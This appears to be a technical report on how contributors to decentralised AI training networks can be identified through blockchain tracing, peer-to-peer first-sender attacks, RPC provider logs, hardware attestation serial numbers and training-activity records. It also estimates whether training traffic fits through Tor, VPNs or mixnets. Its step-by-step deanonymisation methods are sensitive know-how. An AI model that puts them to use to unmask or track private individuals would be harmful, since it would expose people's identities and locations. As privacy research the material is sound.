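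Besides an exchange's records, past activity could connect wallets with people. The plaintiff later alleged that some of the defendants had used two of the wallets to publish NFTs, which are unique digital items recorded on a blockchain. One of these wallets had sent money, through several others, to an address that the plaintiff calls a suspected laundering service. The defence expert disputed this label, noting that the address earned interest on its ether, which the expert thought unusual for a launderer. The plaintiff's expert replied that the address had handled stolen money several times and that earning interest was not unusual.

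In November 2025, the judge found that the allegations had some factual basis and let five of the plaintiff's seven claims proceed, at least in part. Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025) reported the ruling as a defeat for the defendants, but the judge did not have to decide who was right, and the ruling does not establish that the defendants took part in the theft.

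A private investigator known as ZachXBT published a separate analysis in October 2025. According to Protos' *ZachXBT cracks Railgun privacy to expose Bittensor hacker*, ZachXBT matched withdrawals from Railgun to deposits by their unusual amounts and the short time between them. Protos also reports that one defendant had admitted to owning wallets in the analysis but denied any part in the theft. If so, that person's ownership of the wallets is no longer in dispute, and the argument is about how the money got there. *How Criminals Used Anime NFTs To Launder $28 Million Bittensor Hack* (Manning, 2025) notes that ZachXBT called the evidence circumstantial.

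### Why a trace can fail

Railgun and similar services, often called mixers, combine many users' money so that an outsider cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. How well this works depends on how the user behaves. Someone who deposits 333.6 ether and withdraws 333 an hour later has an anonymity set of about one. The same person would be much harder to pick out if they withdrew that amount over several months, in round sums that many other people also withdraw.

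The privacy coin Monero hides transaction amounts and conceals each sender among decoys. ZachXBT found that the attackers had swapped some of the Bittensor money for Monero at instant exchanges, which convert one currency into another without requiring an account. The public trail stops there, although the exchange may have a record of the Monero address it paid.

Other exchanges cannot name a customer because they do not check identities. eXch, one of the ten exchanges in the Bittensor case, advertised that it did no such checks. German police seized its servers in April 2025. Even when an exchange does check, some people sell their verified accounts, so its records may identify the seller instead of the person using the account. Login IP addresses can sometimes reveal this, for instance if a customer registered in one country always logs in from another.

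Clustering can also link unrelated people. Since 2013, some Bitcoin wallets have let strangers combine their payments in a single transaction through CoinJoin, a technique designed to defeat the common-input rule. In a training network, a company that manages miners for several customers might use the same coldkey for all of them.

Small error rates matter even in small runs. The 70 participants that Lidin and colleagues counted in Covenant-72B form 2,415 possible pairs. A rule that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 24 false links, enough to put many of these participants in false groups. As in the Meta case, a claimed link is hard to judge without knowing how often the rule links unrelated accounts.

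### Finding the first sender

An observer can try to link a wallet to an IP address by watching how its transactions spread. A node, which is a machine running the blockchain's software, sends each new transaction to its neighbours, which pass it on until most of the network has it within seconds. An observer connected to many nodes can record which one delivers a transaction first, and that node may be where the transaction came from.

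Biryukov, Khovratovich and Pustogarov showed in *Deanonymisation of Clients in Bitcoin P2P Network* (2014) how to identify even nodes behind a home router, which an observer cannot contact directly:

1. The observer connects to as many reachable nodes as possible.
2. A home node joins the network by connecting to eight of these reachable nodes, its entry nodes. It also announces its own IP address, and the entry nodes pass the announcement on.
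3. The observer notes which nodes pass on the announcement first, and so learns which entry nodes belong to the home address.
4. When several of the same entry nodes are the first to deliver a new transaction, the observer attributes it to that home address.

The three researchers estimated that this attack would identify the right address for 11% to 60% of transactions, depending on how much disruption the attacker was willing to cause. The attack could also tell apart users who share a public IP address, because each has a different set of entry nodes.

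In 2015, Bitcoin's developers changed how nodes pass on transactions. Nodes had sent each transaction to one neighbour at a time in random order. After the change, they waited a separate random time before sending it to each neighbour. *Deanonymization in the Bitcoin P2P Network* (Fanti and Viswanath, 2017) analysed both methods mathematically and in simulations, and concluded that neither offered much anonymity.

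A simplified model shows why random delays do little to hide a transaction's source. Suppose every node has eight ordinary neighbours, the network has no loops, and an observer has one connection to each node. Nodes send each copy of a transaction after a random delay with the same average. The first node to send the observer the transaction is then its source about 29% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a random guess among 10,000 nodes. With ten connections to each node, the figure rises to about 74%, because the source is more likely to contact the observer before any other node. If several transactions from the same wallet point to the same node, the observer has much stronger evidence that it is the source.

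### How Ethereum's validators gave themselves away

*Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (2022) cites an analysis that found both address clustering and IP linking difficult on Ethereum. In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024), Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues found a way to link accounts to IP addresses that hardly depends on which peer delivers a message first.

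An Ethereum validator is an account that has put down a deposit of 32 ether and votes on new blocks. It has no connection with the validators that score work in a training network. One node can host any number of them. The method uses the rules for passing on votes:

1. Every validator votes once in each 6.4-minute period. Ethereum has more than a million validators, so it divides the votes among 64 channels, called subnets, and assigns each validator to a new one every period.
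2. By default, a node passes on other validators' votes in only two subnets. It still has to send out the votes of its own validators, whichever subnets they belong to.
3. If a node delivers a vote in one of the other 62 subnets, the vote therefore probably comes from a validator on that node.
4. Over many periods, about 97% of the votes of a node's own validators (62 out of 64) fall outside its two subnets. Nearly all the votes it passes on for others fall inside them.

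A single vote is weak evidence, because a node sometimes briefly joins another subnet to collect votes there. Heimbach and colleagues therefore assigned a validator to a node only if several conditions held. For a node with two subnets, at least 87% of the validator's votes had to fall outside them. The observer also had to receive at least a tenth of the votes it expected from that validator, and clearly more than it received from a typical validator through the same node. The researchers excluded nodes that passed on votes in all 64 subnets, because the method cannot work on them.

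The team ran four modified nodes in Virginia, Frankfurt, Seoul and Zurich for three days in May 2024. Roughly half of the reachable peers, 4,372 in total, stayed connected to the nodes for the minimum time needed, about three and a half hours. The team found validators on 52% of these peers and concluded that another 38% had none. Most of the rest remained unclear.

At first, this method located about 252,000 validators. But 17 peers appeared to host large numbers of unrelated validators, one of them more than 84,000. These peers were probably relay services that pass on messages quickly for paying customers, in which case the method had found the relays instead of the validators' own machines. The team excluded them, which removed over a third of the matches and left 161,057 validators, more than 15% of all validators.

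The study could only check its results indirectly because nobody has a list of the validators' true locations. For 794 peers, more than one of the four nodes had found validators, and in 762 cases they found exactly the same ones. The method is therefore consistent, but an error built into it would appear at all four nodes. Wallet records provide a more independent check. The study looked at which accounts had paid the validators' deposits and collected their fees, and at whether the validators had consecutive numbers. On 94% of the peers, the validators appeared to belong together, though that figure is somewhat inflated because peers with only one validator passed automatically.

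The number of validators located depended heavily on where the observing node ran. The Zurich node located 132,443 validators and the Seoul node only 11,185, so failing to find an account from one place is weak evidence that it is well hidden. Each node cost about $100 a day to run, mostly in cloud providers' charges for network traffic, and the researchers think a home connection would have been enough.

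Around half of the peers with validators used home internet providers, although cloud companies hosted about 90% of the validators. An attacker could make money from knowing validators' IP addresses, because Ethereum announces at least six minutes in advance which validator will create each block. Whoever creates the following block could flood that validator's machine with traffic during the four seconds it has to publish, then collect the fees it missed.

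### Ways to hide the sender

This method reveals nothing about a node that passes on votes in all 64 subnets, but such a node has to handle far more traffic. Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, which took effect in May 2025, may make that traffic easier to handle. It raised the maximum balance per validator from 32 to 2,048 ether, so an operator can merge up to 64 validators into one and send fewer votes. Merging alone does not hide the validator, because it still votes in subnets outside its node's usual two.

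Operators can also spread their votes over several nodes, or use a separate node to publish blocks, so that an attacker who has located the voting node attacks the wrong machine. A group of operators could also pass on each other's votes. An observer could then identify the group but not which member hosts a given validator, so a group of ten would give an anonymity set of ten. Heimbach and colleagues point out that small operators may have trouble finding partners they trust.

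Dandelion, which Fanti and Viswanath helped to design, hides the source of a transaction by delaying its broadcast. The source sends the transaction to a single neighbour, which passes it to a single neighbour of its own, and so on for several steps before a node broadcasts it to everyone. An observer who traces the broadcast finds this last node, which is usually not the source. Monero adopted a later version, Dandelion++, in 2020.

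The extra steps add delay, which Ethereum's developers considered incompatible with a system that rewards quick publication. Registering for a training run is less urgent, so a delay of several seconds would do no harm.

### The companies that connect wallets to blockchains

Most people don't run a blockchain node. Their wallet sends its transactions to an RPC service, a server that passes them on to the blockchain and looks up balances. *Time Tells All* (2025) notes that MetaMask, the most popular Ethereum wallet, relies on an RPC service called Infura. Tracing a MetaMask transaction to its first sender therefore reveals the IP address of Infura's server rather than the user's.

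Infura's operator, Consensys, sees both the IP address and the wallet address, so it can link them directly. In November 2022, Consensys, which also makes MetaMask, disclosed that Infura collected both when users sent transactions. After complaints, it said it would cut storage of this data to seven days. If a wallet requests the balances of several accounts at once, the operator can also guess that they belong to one person, even if no money has ever moved between them.

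An outsider can sometimes link a wallet to an IP address too. After sending a transaction, a wallet queries its access point to check whether the blockchain has confirmed it. *Time Tells All* describes an attack by an observer who can watch a user's encrypted internet traffic, as an internet provider could. The observer cannot read the query but can see when the wallet sends it, and can look up which accounts had a transaction confirmed at about that time. The paper reports success rates above 95% against ordinary users of Ethereum, Bitcoin and Solana.

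One observation usually leaves many candidates, but repetition quickly reduces them. Suppose that 200 accounts have a transaction confirmed at the right moment, out of 500,000 that are active that day. If the observer sees the user make a second transaction, again with 200 candidates, the expected number of wrong accounts on both lists is

200 × 200 / 500,000 = 0.08

The true account is then probably the only one left, provided that accounts act independently and that exchange wallets, which appear in nearly every block, have already been removed.

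Training contributors also use access points. Bittensor's software connects by default to one that the Opentensor Foundation runs, so the foundation may be able to see which IP addresses register which hotkeys. A contributor can choose another access point or run a node. Psyche uses Solana, where a node needs such a powerful machine that few contributors are likely to run one. Alchemy, which keeps the email-linked wallets for Gensyn's RL Swarm, also sells access to blockchains. If RL Swarm's transactions went through Alchemy's servers, Alchemy could have had a contributor's email, wallet and IP addresses.

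### When an investigator needs these methods

In many training networks, an investigator can look up the link between an account and an IP address. The table compares the main designs.

| Network | Where account and IP address come together | Is there a reason to look for the first sender? |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor, with a published miner address | On the public blockchain | No, except to check the published address |
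| Covenant-72B, without a published address | In Cloudflare's records and possibly those of an access point | Yes, if the contributor runs a blockchain node |
| INTELLECT-2 | In Prime Intellect's records | Yes, under the same condition |
| Psyche | Among admitted peers, if they can match Solana accounts to node IDs | Rarely |
| Gensyn RL Swarm | The blockchain links wallet to peer ID, and the directory links peer ID to IP address | No |
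| Pluralis | The directory links peer ID to IP address; no wallet is involved | No |

Where inference is necessary, it would be harder than in Ethereum. An Ethereum validator casts about 675 votes in three days, all of which an observer can use, but a Covenant-72B miner might have sent the blockchain a single registration and then communicated only through storage buckets. An observer who wasn't already watching would have missed the registration, and most contributors probably used somebody else's access point. An investigator who starts after the run depends on whatever logs the access point and Cloudflare have kept.

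Payments are easier to investigate afterwards because the blockchain keeps every transfer. A contributor who hid their IP address throughout a training run can still link their name to the run years later by selling the rewards through an exchange account.

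## What attestation records reveal

A contributor can use a new wallet and a new IP address for every training run, but will probably keep using the same hardware. Some data-centre chips can sign a statement that includes the equivalent of a serial number. A network that collected these statements could recognise a machine whatever account it used. The training networks described so far instead collect evidence of what work a peer did, which doesn't identify the chip that did it.

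People use the word "attestation" for two kinds of evidence, hardware attestation and computation proofs. Hardware attestation is a statement, signed by a key inside a chip, about which device and software are running. A computation proof is data showing that a peer did the work it was assigned. Ethereum also uses the word for its validators' votes, which can expose an IP address but contain nothing about the hardware.

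### How a chip proves what it is

Intel and NVIDIA developed hardware attestation for customers who run software on other people's machines. A hospital that sends patient data to a cloud server, for example, may want proof that the server has a genuine chip that hides the data from the server's owner. Intel's SGX protects part of a program this way, and its newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a physical one).

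Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* takes customers through a TDX check, and Intel (2020) specifies the certificates behind it. The check works roughly like this:

1. The verifier, a program that checks the evidence, supplies a random number. Nobody can then pass off an old statement as a new one.
2. The processor calculates hashes (short fingerprints) of the software that started in the virtual machine, and puts them in a report with the random number.
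3. A key on the machine signs the report. A second key, unique to the processor and its current patch level, vouches for the first.
4. The machine sends this signed report, called a quote, with Intel's certificate for the second key.
5. The verifier checks the chain of signatures from this certificate up to Intel's root certificate. It also checks that Intel has not revoked any of the certificates, and that the hashes match the software it expects.

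NVIDIA publishes fewer details about its GPUs. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the procedure for the H100 from patents, presentations and experiments with its driver:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from measurements of its firmware and security settings. The factory key signs a certificate for this new key.
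3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates leading up to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurement records, and the verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA.

A GPU cannot provide this protection alone. It needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU, so a full check covers both chips.

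### Which fields are unique to a device

Every Intel certificate of this type must contain a 16-byte Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which is unique to one processor or one multiprocessor server. When the owner installs security updates, the signing key changes but the PPID stays the same, so an investigator who compared keys instead of PPIDs could mistake an updated machine for a new one.

For NVIDIA GPUs, the most useful field is the ueid. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists it as part of the signed result from the company's verification service. IETF's *RFC 9711*, the standard that NVIDIA follows, treats the ueid as effectively a serial number. In a sample result from Intel (2026), each GPU in the machine has its own ueid, and the certificates behind the GPUs' reports expire at the end of the year 9999.

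| Field | What it identifies | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel PPID | One processor or multi-processor server | Not with security updates |
| Intel signing key | The same, at one patch level | With security updates |
| Intel FMSPC | A processor or server model | Not with security updates |
| NVIDIA ueid | One GPU | Not with driver updates |
| NVIDIA driver and firmware versions | Software that many GPUs share | With updates |

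One request to Intel's verification service can cover eight GPUs. A peer with eight B200s, the minimum expected in Covenant-72B, would present eight GPU serial numbers as well as its processor's PPID. If the contributor later moved four of the GPUs to another server and opened a new wallet, those four serial numbers would still link the two peers.

A PPID or ueid does not depend on the account that presents it, so anyone with records from two accounts can compare the identifiers. The verifier always has access to them. If a training network used Intel's service, Intel would check the processor and forward the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. Both companies would receive identifiers, and so would the network when the result came back.

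Even if a contributor runs the verifier at home, it still contacts NVIDIA to check whether the certificates are valid. These requests normally contain a certificate's serial number, and they reach NVIDIA from the verifier's IP address. Intel also recommends that customers include an NVIDIA access key with their requests. If each contributor used a personal key, NVIDIA could link each contributor's GPUs to their account.

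A draft privacy standard, *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), warns that a malicious verifier could use attestation to force people to reveal sensitive data. Encryption hides the evidence from bystanders but not from the verifier. NVIDIA's result format may offer a partial solution, because it puts the overall result in one signed token and the details of each GPU in separate ones. In principle, a contributor could show a network only the overall token, which contains hashes of the others but no serial numbers. But NVIDIA would still have received the identifiers, and the network could no longer tell whether two wallets used the same GPU.

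### Two wallets on one machine

Suppose a training network requires every new peer to provide an Intel quote that includes the random number and a hash of the peer's wallet address. Wallet A joins on Monday from an IP address in Ohio, and wallet B joins on Thursday from one in Spain. The two wallets have never exchanged money and use different peer IDs, but their quotes contain the same PPID.

The attestation records show that both peers ran on the same processor. Since a server is unlikely to have crossed the Atlantic in three days, at least one of the IP addresses probably belonged to a VPN or another relay. Without the hash of the wallet address, the quote would show that the processor exists but not that it was working for that wallet.

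Whether the two wallets have the same controller depends on who else could use the machine. If it is in somebody's home, the wallets probably do. But a cloud server can run virtual machines for several customers at once. The virtual machine in Google's instructions has only four virtual processors, a small part of a server, so two strangers could easily present the same PPID on the same day.

A matching GPU serial number is stronger evidence that two wallets share an operator if both present it at the same time. A GPU in protected mode normally belongs to one virtual machine at a time, so both peers would be running in the same virtual machine. If the wallets present it a week apart, one customer may have returned the machine before another rented it.

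The chance of such a coincidence depends on the number of machines for rent. Suppose that 20 unrelated contributors each rent an eight-GPU server, at different times, from a marketplace with 50 of them. The contributors form 190 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 50 chance of getting the same server, so on average 3.8 pairs would share a server by chance. With 2,000 servers, the expected number would fall to about 0.1.

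An attacker could also forge the matching fields. Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum, points out that someone with physical access to a server can break its protections, for instance by attaching a device to the memory connections. An attacker who extracted the signing keys this way could produce quotes for that processor from anywhere, or sell the keys to several strangers, who would then all appear to be using the same machine.

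### From a device to its buyer

To find the buyer from a serial number, an investigator would have to start with the chipmaker's sales records. These usually lead to a server manufacturer or distributor, which may have sold the machine to a reseller that then sold it to a data centre. The investigator needs a record linking the serial number to the customer at every sale.

No central register exists to fill the gaps. Ansari notes that registries of AI chips are still proposals, and that US export controls provide no technical means of verifying who uses a chip after its sale. A machine keeps the same identifiers when its owner resells it, so an investigator who finds an old sales record may accuse the previous owner.

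Intel's certificate service also stores descriptive data about the server platforms registered with it, even in a mode where it discards their root keys. A request for a certificate can include a key from the requester's Intel account, but in a data centre the operator would usually make the request, so the account would lead to the operator and not to the customer renting the server.

Standard attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats this as a security weakness, because a customer cannot tell whether a server is in a guarded data centre or in an attacker's possession. It proposes adding a second signature from the infrastructure's owner. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a similar plan by Intel, called Platform Ownership Endorsements.

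Google already has a public registry of its TDX machines. Anyone with a quote can look up its PPID there and find the machine's region and the date Google last renewed its certificates. The Proof of Cloud Alliance is building a registry for several companies' data centres. According to zkVerify (2025), which joined the alliance, several members check and sign every entry before it goes in.

These registries are meant to make customers safer, but they would also help an investigator who had a peer's quote without its real IP address. The investigator could find out that the machine belonged to Google, and would then know to request Google's customer records. A PPID missing from Google's registry reveals much less, since the machine could be at another cloud company or in a home.

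Google's quotes also contain a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number. An outsider cannot read these values from the hash, but someone who already has them can confirm a match. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* shows that another type of Google attestation can contain the customer's project ID in readable form. Customers can choose this ID, and some include their company's name.

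### Signing without revealing which chip

A chip can prove that it is genuine without identifying itself. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a method for this, direct anonymous attestation (DAA), in 2004, and an industry group adopted it for the TPM, a security chip found in many PCs. Chen's *Direct Anonymous Attestation* explains that a DAA signature convinces a verifier that the signer belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is.

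In outline, DAA works like this:

1. The chip creates a secret number f. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks that the chip is genuine and signs f without seeing it.
2. To sign a message, the chip produces a mathematical proof that it has such a signed secret, without revealing either the secret or the issuer's signature.
3. It also sends a pseudonym, N = Bᶠ mod p. Here p is a large prime number, B is a number that the chip and the verifier agree on, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p.

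If a verifier always uses the same B, a chip always has the same pseudonym with that verifier, so the verifier can link the chip's signatures. If B is new and random for each signature, the pseudonyms look unrelated.

For example, if p = 23 and a chip's secret is f = 6, a training run that uses B = 5 receives the pseudonym 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 every time. Another run that uses B = 7 receives 7⁶ mod 23 = 4. With numbers this small, anyone could find f by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers too large for this to be feasible.

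If each chip had one pseudonym per run and a different one in every other run, a training network could stop one machine from collecting rewards through five wallets. The network could reject a repeated pseudonym without learning which chip was behind it, and could not match the chip to an account in another run. Someone with eight machines could still join eight times, because the network would be counting chips.

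DAA has no master key for unmasking a signer. If someone extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, verifiers can calculate the matching pseudonym and reject the chip's signatures. Intel's version, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), could also block a misbehaving chip without knowing its secret, by using a signature the chip had made.

Intel used EPID for SGX, but ended its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. Intel said that many products that used the service were no longer supported, and that newer ones work only with ordinary certificates. It had given another reason in a 2022 support article: data-centre customers preferred certificates because these gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure.

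With EPID, a verifier had to send each quote to Intel for checking. A verifier that uses certificates can do most of the checking itself, but it receives the PPID. This matters little to a cloud company, which has no reason to hide its processors from itself. But contributors who want to stay anonymous lost their main protection against being recognized across accounts.

### What computation proofs record

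INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC, a method for checking that a worker had run the right model. As the model generated an answer, the worker's software recorded some of the model's internal values every 32 tokens and condensed them into a short commitment. A validator fed the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compared the values. Checking an answer this way is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a model can process a finished text all at once.

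Different GPUs produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so TOPLOC deliberately tolerates small deviations that would otherwise make honest workers fail its check. A commitment is therefore poor evidence of which GPU produced an answer, though it is good evidence of which model was used.

Attestation records can link an account to a time. Jaghouar and colleagues describe how each upload triggered a blockchain event that prompted the validators to check the file. Anyone who could read these events and match them to workers' addresses could work out when each worker was active.

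Covenant-72B's scoring system, Gauntlet, evaluated the updates that peers submitted. The validator also kept a ranking of peers across rounds, which gave each account a performance history. Peers were expected to use at least eight B200s, but nothing in the scoring that Lidin and colleagues describe checks the hardware. An equally good update from other GPUs would presumably have received the same score if it had arrived on time.

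In Psyche, the coordinator randomly selects some peers as witnesses in each training step. A witness reports which results it has received from other peers by sending the coordinator a Bloom filter, a compact summary of a list that can be used to check whether an item is probably on it. The filter starts as a row of zeros. For each result, several hash functions select positions in the row, and the software changes these to ones. If any of a result's positions is still zero, the witness did not include that result.

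If all of them are ones, the item is probably on the list, but other results may have filled those positions by chance. For a row of m bits, k hash functions and n results, the chance of such a false match is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

A Bloom filter with 1,024 bits, four hash functions and 50 recorded results gives a false match about 0.1% of the time. An investigator would need a copy of a result, or its hash, to test whether it was recorded. The witness's report shows that the witness's account was active in the step it covers and which results probably reached it, but not that anyone calculated those results honestly. Nous Research calls practical verification of the training work an open problem.

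Over a long run, the gaps in these histories could reveal as much as the entries. Suppose two peers each miss five of 1,000 rounds. If their absences are unrelated, they would both miss an average of 5 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.025 rounds, so missing the same five would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The peers might share an owner, but they might also be in the same data centre or have crashed from the same software bug.

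Some networks collect hardware details separately from attestation. INTELLECT-2's workers sent the operator hardware details that no chip had signed, so a contributor who altered the software could have falsified them. An unusual combination of GPU, memory and storage could still make a machine recognisable. If one machine in 100 has a certain configuration, about three machines in a network of 300 will share it, giving each an anonymity set of about three.

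Jaghouar and colleagues do not mention serial numbers among these details, but most training software could collect them, because any program that can use an NVIDIA GPU can normally read its unique ID without attestation. A contributor who wants to know whether a network can recognise their GPU should therefore check what the network's software uploads, even if the network does not use attestation.

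### Which networks require hardware attestation

None of the five training networks appears to have required hardware attestation in the runs described here. Gensyn's *Infrastructure*, for example, lists a blockchain identity for every participant and cryptographic proof of computation, but no check of the chip.

Hardware attestation is more common in services that rent out machines or host applications. The decentralised computing network io.net offers protected virtual machines with H200 GPUs, and its guide *Confidential Compute Attestation* explains how customers can check that the GPUs are genuine. Phala, which hosts applications in protected virtual machines, checks that a machine is running the right software before giving it secret keys, according to its *Attestation Integration*. Customers could use such machines to train models or run finished ones, but these checks are not an entry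 requirement for a shared training run.

Training networks have a reason to adopt attestation, since it could show that a peer was running unmodified software without anyone repeating its work. Using attestation across several GPUs has also become easier. When Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025, NVIDIA had disabled protected mode for groups of H100s, but by June 2026 Intel's service could check eight GPUs together.

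Networks built for consumer cards would have a harder time using this type of attestation, because NVIDIA limits it to hardware that supports confidential computing. Agora accepts the RTX 4090, which lacks that support. If Pluralis required hardware attestation, it would have to turn away contributors with these cards.

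## Whether training traffic fits through Tor, mixnets and VPNs

A contributor can hide their IP address from other peers and storage companies by using an anonymizing overlay, which relays traffic so that the recipient sees the relay's address instead. But overlays slow traffic down, and some training peers have to move tens of gigabytes every round. Nobody seems to have published a test of a live training run over an overlay, so an estimate has to combine the known sizes of training updates with the speeds that researchers and operators report for other traffic.

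### What each overlay does

A VPN (virtual private network) encrypts a customer's traffic and sends it through the VPN company's server. The company sees both the customer's address and the destinations, so the customer has to trust it. Independent speed measurements of ordinary VPNs are scarce. The closest recent substitute is *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026), which tested 35 commercial proxy services used in China to get around censorship. The median download speed from a cloud server in Beijing was about 132 megabits per second (Mbit/s), falling to 72 in the slowest hour. Direct connections were less than half as fast, so a VPN elsewhere may well do better.

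Tor sends traffic through three relays, most of them run by volunteers. The user's software encrypts the data in three layers, and each relay removes one. The entry relay has the user's address and the exit relay has the destination, but neither has both. The user's anonymity therefore depends on no single observer watching both ends of the path.

In early December 2026, relay operator Nothing to Hide's *Tor Network Health Dashboard* listed 10,322 relays with a total capacity of 1,338 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The median exit relay could carry 136 Mbit/s and the median middle relay 37 Mbit/s, shared among all of each relay's users. Tor's software picks fast relays more often, so a typical path has more capacity than these medians suggest.

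One user's share of this capacity is harder to estimate. The graphs on the Tor Project's *Performance* page show the speed of downloads between their fourth and fifth mebibyte, which is a poor guide to transfers of several gigabytes. Until 2022, Tor allowed only 1,000 cells of 512 bytes each to be in transit on a path at once, which limited a path with a round trip of 0.4 seconds to about 10 Mbit/s. *Congestion Control Arrives in Tor 0.4.7-stable!*, by the Tor developer mikeperry (2022), describes the new method that removed this limit. Tor has since added Conflux, which by default splits a stream over two paths, according to *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026). Ten Mbit/s is therefore a cautious figure for Tor today, and many paths are probably faster.

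I2P resembles Tor, but most users' machines also relay traffic for others. The sender and the receiver each choose a chain of typically three relays, so data passes through about six machines, some on home connections. I2P mainly connects services inside its own network and has few exits to the ordinary internet. Good recent measurements of large transfers are lacking, but the design gives no reason to expect I2P to be faster than Tor.

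A mixnet also hides the timing of traffic. Its relays hold each packet for a random time, so packets leave in a different order than they arrived. *Are we collaborative yet?* (Davitt, Ristea and Murdoch, 2026) notes that recent designs have cut the delay from hours to seconds. In Nym, the best-known mixnet in operation, a packet passes through an entry gateway, three mix nodes and an exit gateway, so no single node sees both ends. But users still have to trust the Nym project to some extent, because a server run by the project decides which nodes serve in which position, as Cao and Green (2026) found in *Analysis and Attacks on the Reputation System of Nym*.

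By default, a user's software on the Nym mixnet sends 50 packets a second in its main stream, each carrying 2 kilobytes, and sends decoy packets when it has no data to send. This caps the speed at about 100 kilobytes per second, or 0.8 Mbit/s. Each mix node holds a packet for 15 milliseconds on average, which adds about 90 milliseconds to a round trip, not counting travel time between nodes. Newer controls let users raise the sending rate or shorten the delay, though Nym warns that doing so can weaken the protection.

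Nym also sells a faster mode that skips the mix nodes and works like a VPN with two servers run by different operators. Nym's product team told users to expect 200 to 300 Mbit/s with a good connection (nym-product, 2025, *NymVPN (Nym)*). This mode does not disguise the timing of traffic.

### What a Covenant-72B peer has to transfer

Each of the 64 values that Covenant-72B's software kept from a block of 4,096 took 2 bits, and its position in the block took another 12, because 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. One peer's update was therefore about

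72 × 10⁹ × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 15.75 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 2 GB

This agrees with the reported 146-fold compression if each uncompressed value has 32 bits. Lidin and colleagues calculate that an ideal encoding would need 7.36 bits per position instead of 12. That would shrink the update by a third, but they found that approaching this limit added too much overhead.

With 20 peers in a round, each uploads a 2 GB update and downloads the other 19, about 37 GB. Spread over 20 minutes, this takes 13 Mbit/s up and 250 Mbit/s down. A peer could only spread the transfers out by exchanging one round's updates while training on the next. Covenant-72B's peers exchanged updates between training periods, so their GPUs were idle during transfers.

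At 10 Mbit/s, the upload takes 26 minutes and the download more than eight hours. A faster Tor path would still be too slow for the download, which takes 100 minutes even at 50 Mbit/s. Fetching the files over many Tor paths at once gives only a limited speedup, because Tor's software normally sends all of a user's traffic through one or two long-serving entry relays. The median entry relay can carry 119 Mbit/s. A peer that used all of that capacity would still need 42 minutes for the download, and would leave none for the relay's other users.

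### The 70 seconds that do not add up

Lidin and colleagues give a figure of 70 seconds per exchange, assuming that no node exceeded 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. A single connection with those limits could not have carried the payload in that time, because the upload would take 143 seconds and the 37 GB download about ten minutes. To finish the download in 70 seconds, a peer needs about 4.3 Gbit/s.

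The same gap appears in an earlier run with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 peers. They cite an exchange time of 12 seconds for that run under the same limits, but if it used the same compression settings, the upload would take 16 seconds and the download 49 seconds.

The paper does not explain the difference. The limits may have applied to each of a peer's eight GPUs rather than to the whole peer. The larger run's exchange would then take about 80 seconds at its average participation, and the smaller run's about 8, both fairly close to the reported times. A simpler possibility is that many peers were in data centres with much faster connections than the stated ones.

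The actual run was more demanding than its stated bandwidth suggests. A peer using a VPN at 132 Mbit/s would need 38 minutes for the download, and the other peers would have finished another round by then. The validator checked whether peers were synchronized with the current model, so this peer would probably no longer have been selected.

### How the design changes the answer

The table applies the same arithmetic to other runs, assuming that each overlay is equally fast in both directions.

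| Transfer per round or model version | Size | Proxy service, 132 Mbit/s | Tor, 10 Mbit/s | Nym mixnet, 0.8 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B: upload | 2 GB | 2 minutes | 26 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| Covenant-72B: 19 downloads | 37 GB | 38 minutes | 8.3 hours | 4.3 days |
| 8-billion-parameter model: upload | 0.2 GB | 13 seconds | 3 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 8-billion-parameter model: 14 downloads | 3.1 GB | 3 minutes | 41 minutes | 8.5 hours |
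| INTELLECT-1: exchange, each way | 19 GB | 19 minutes | 4.1 hours | 2.1 days |
| INTELLECT-2: model download | 62 GB | 63 minutes | 14 hours | 7.2 days |

A server could shrink Covenant-72B's downloads by averaging the peers' updates and returning one result. The saving would be limited because peers choose different values to send, so the average of 20 updates has many more non-zero values than any one of them. If the choices were random, about 1,100 of every 4,096 positions would be non-zero. To bring the download to 2 GB, the server would have to compress the average again, down to the size of a single update. Peers would then need only 13 Mbit/s in each direction, but the extra compression might slow learning, and every peer would depend on a central server.

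The exchange time falls in proportion to the size of the model. With 8 billion parameters and a recompressed average, a peer on Tor would spend about six minutes on the exchange, which is tolerable if training periods last 20 minutes. The same exchange would take over an hour on Nym's mixnet. Nym becomes practical at around 1 billion parameters, where an update is 27 MB and takes less than five minutes to send.

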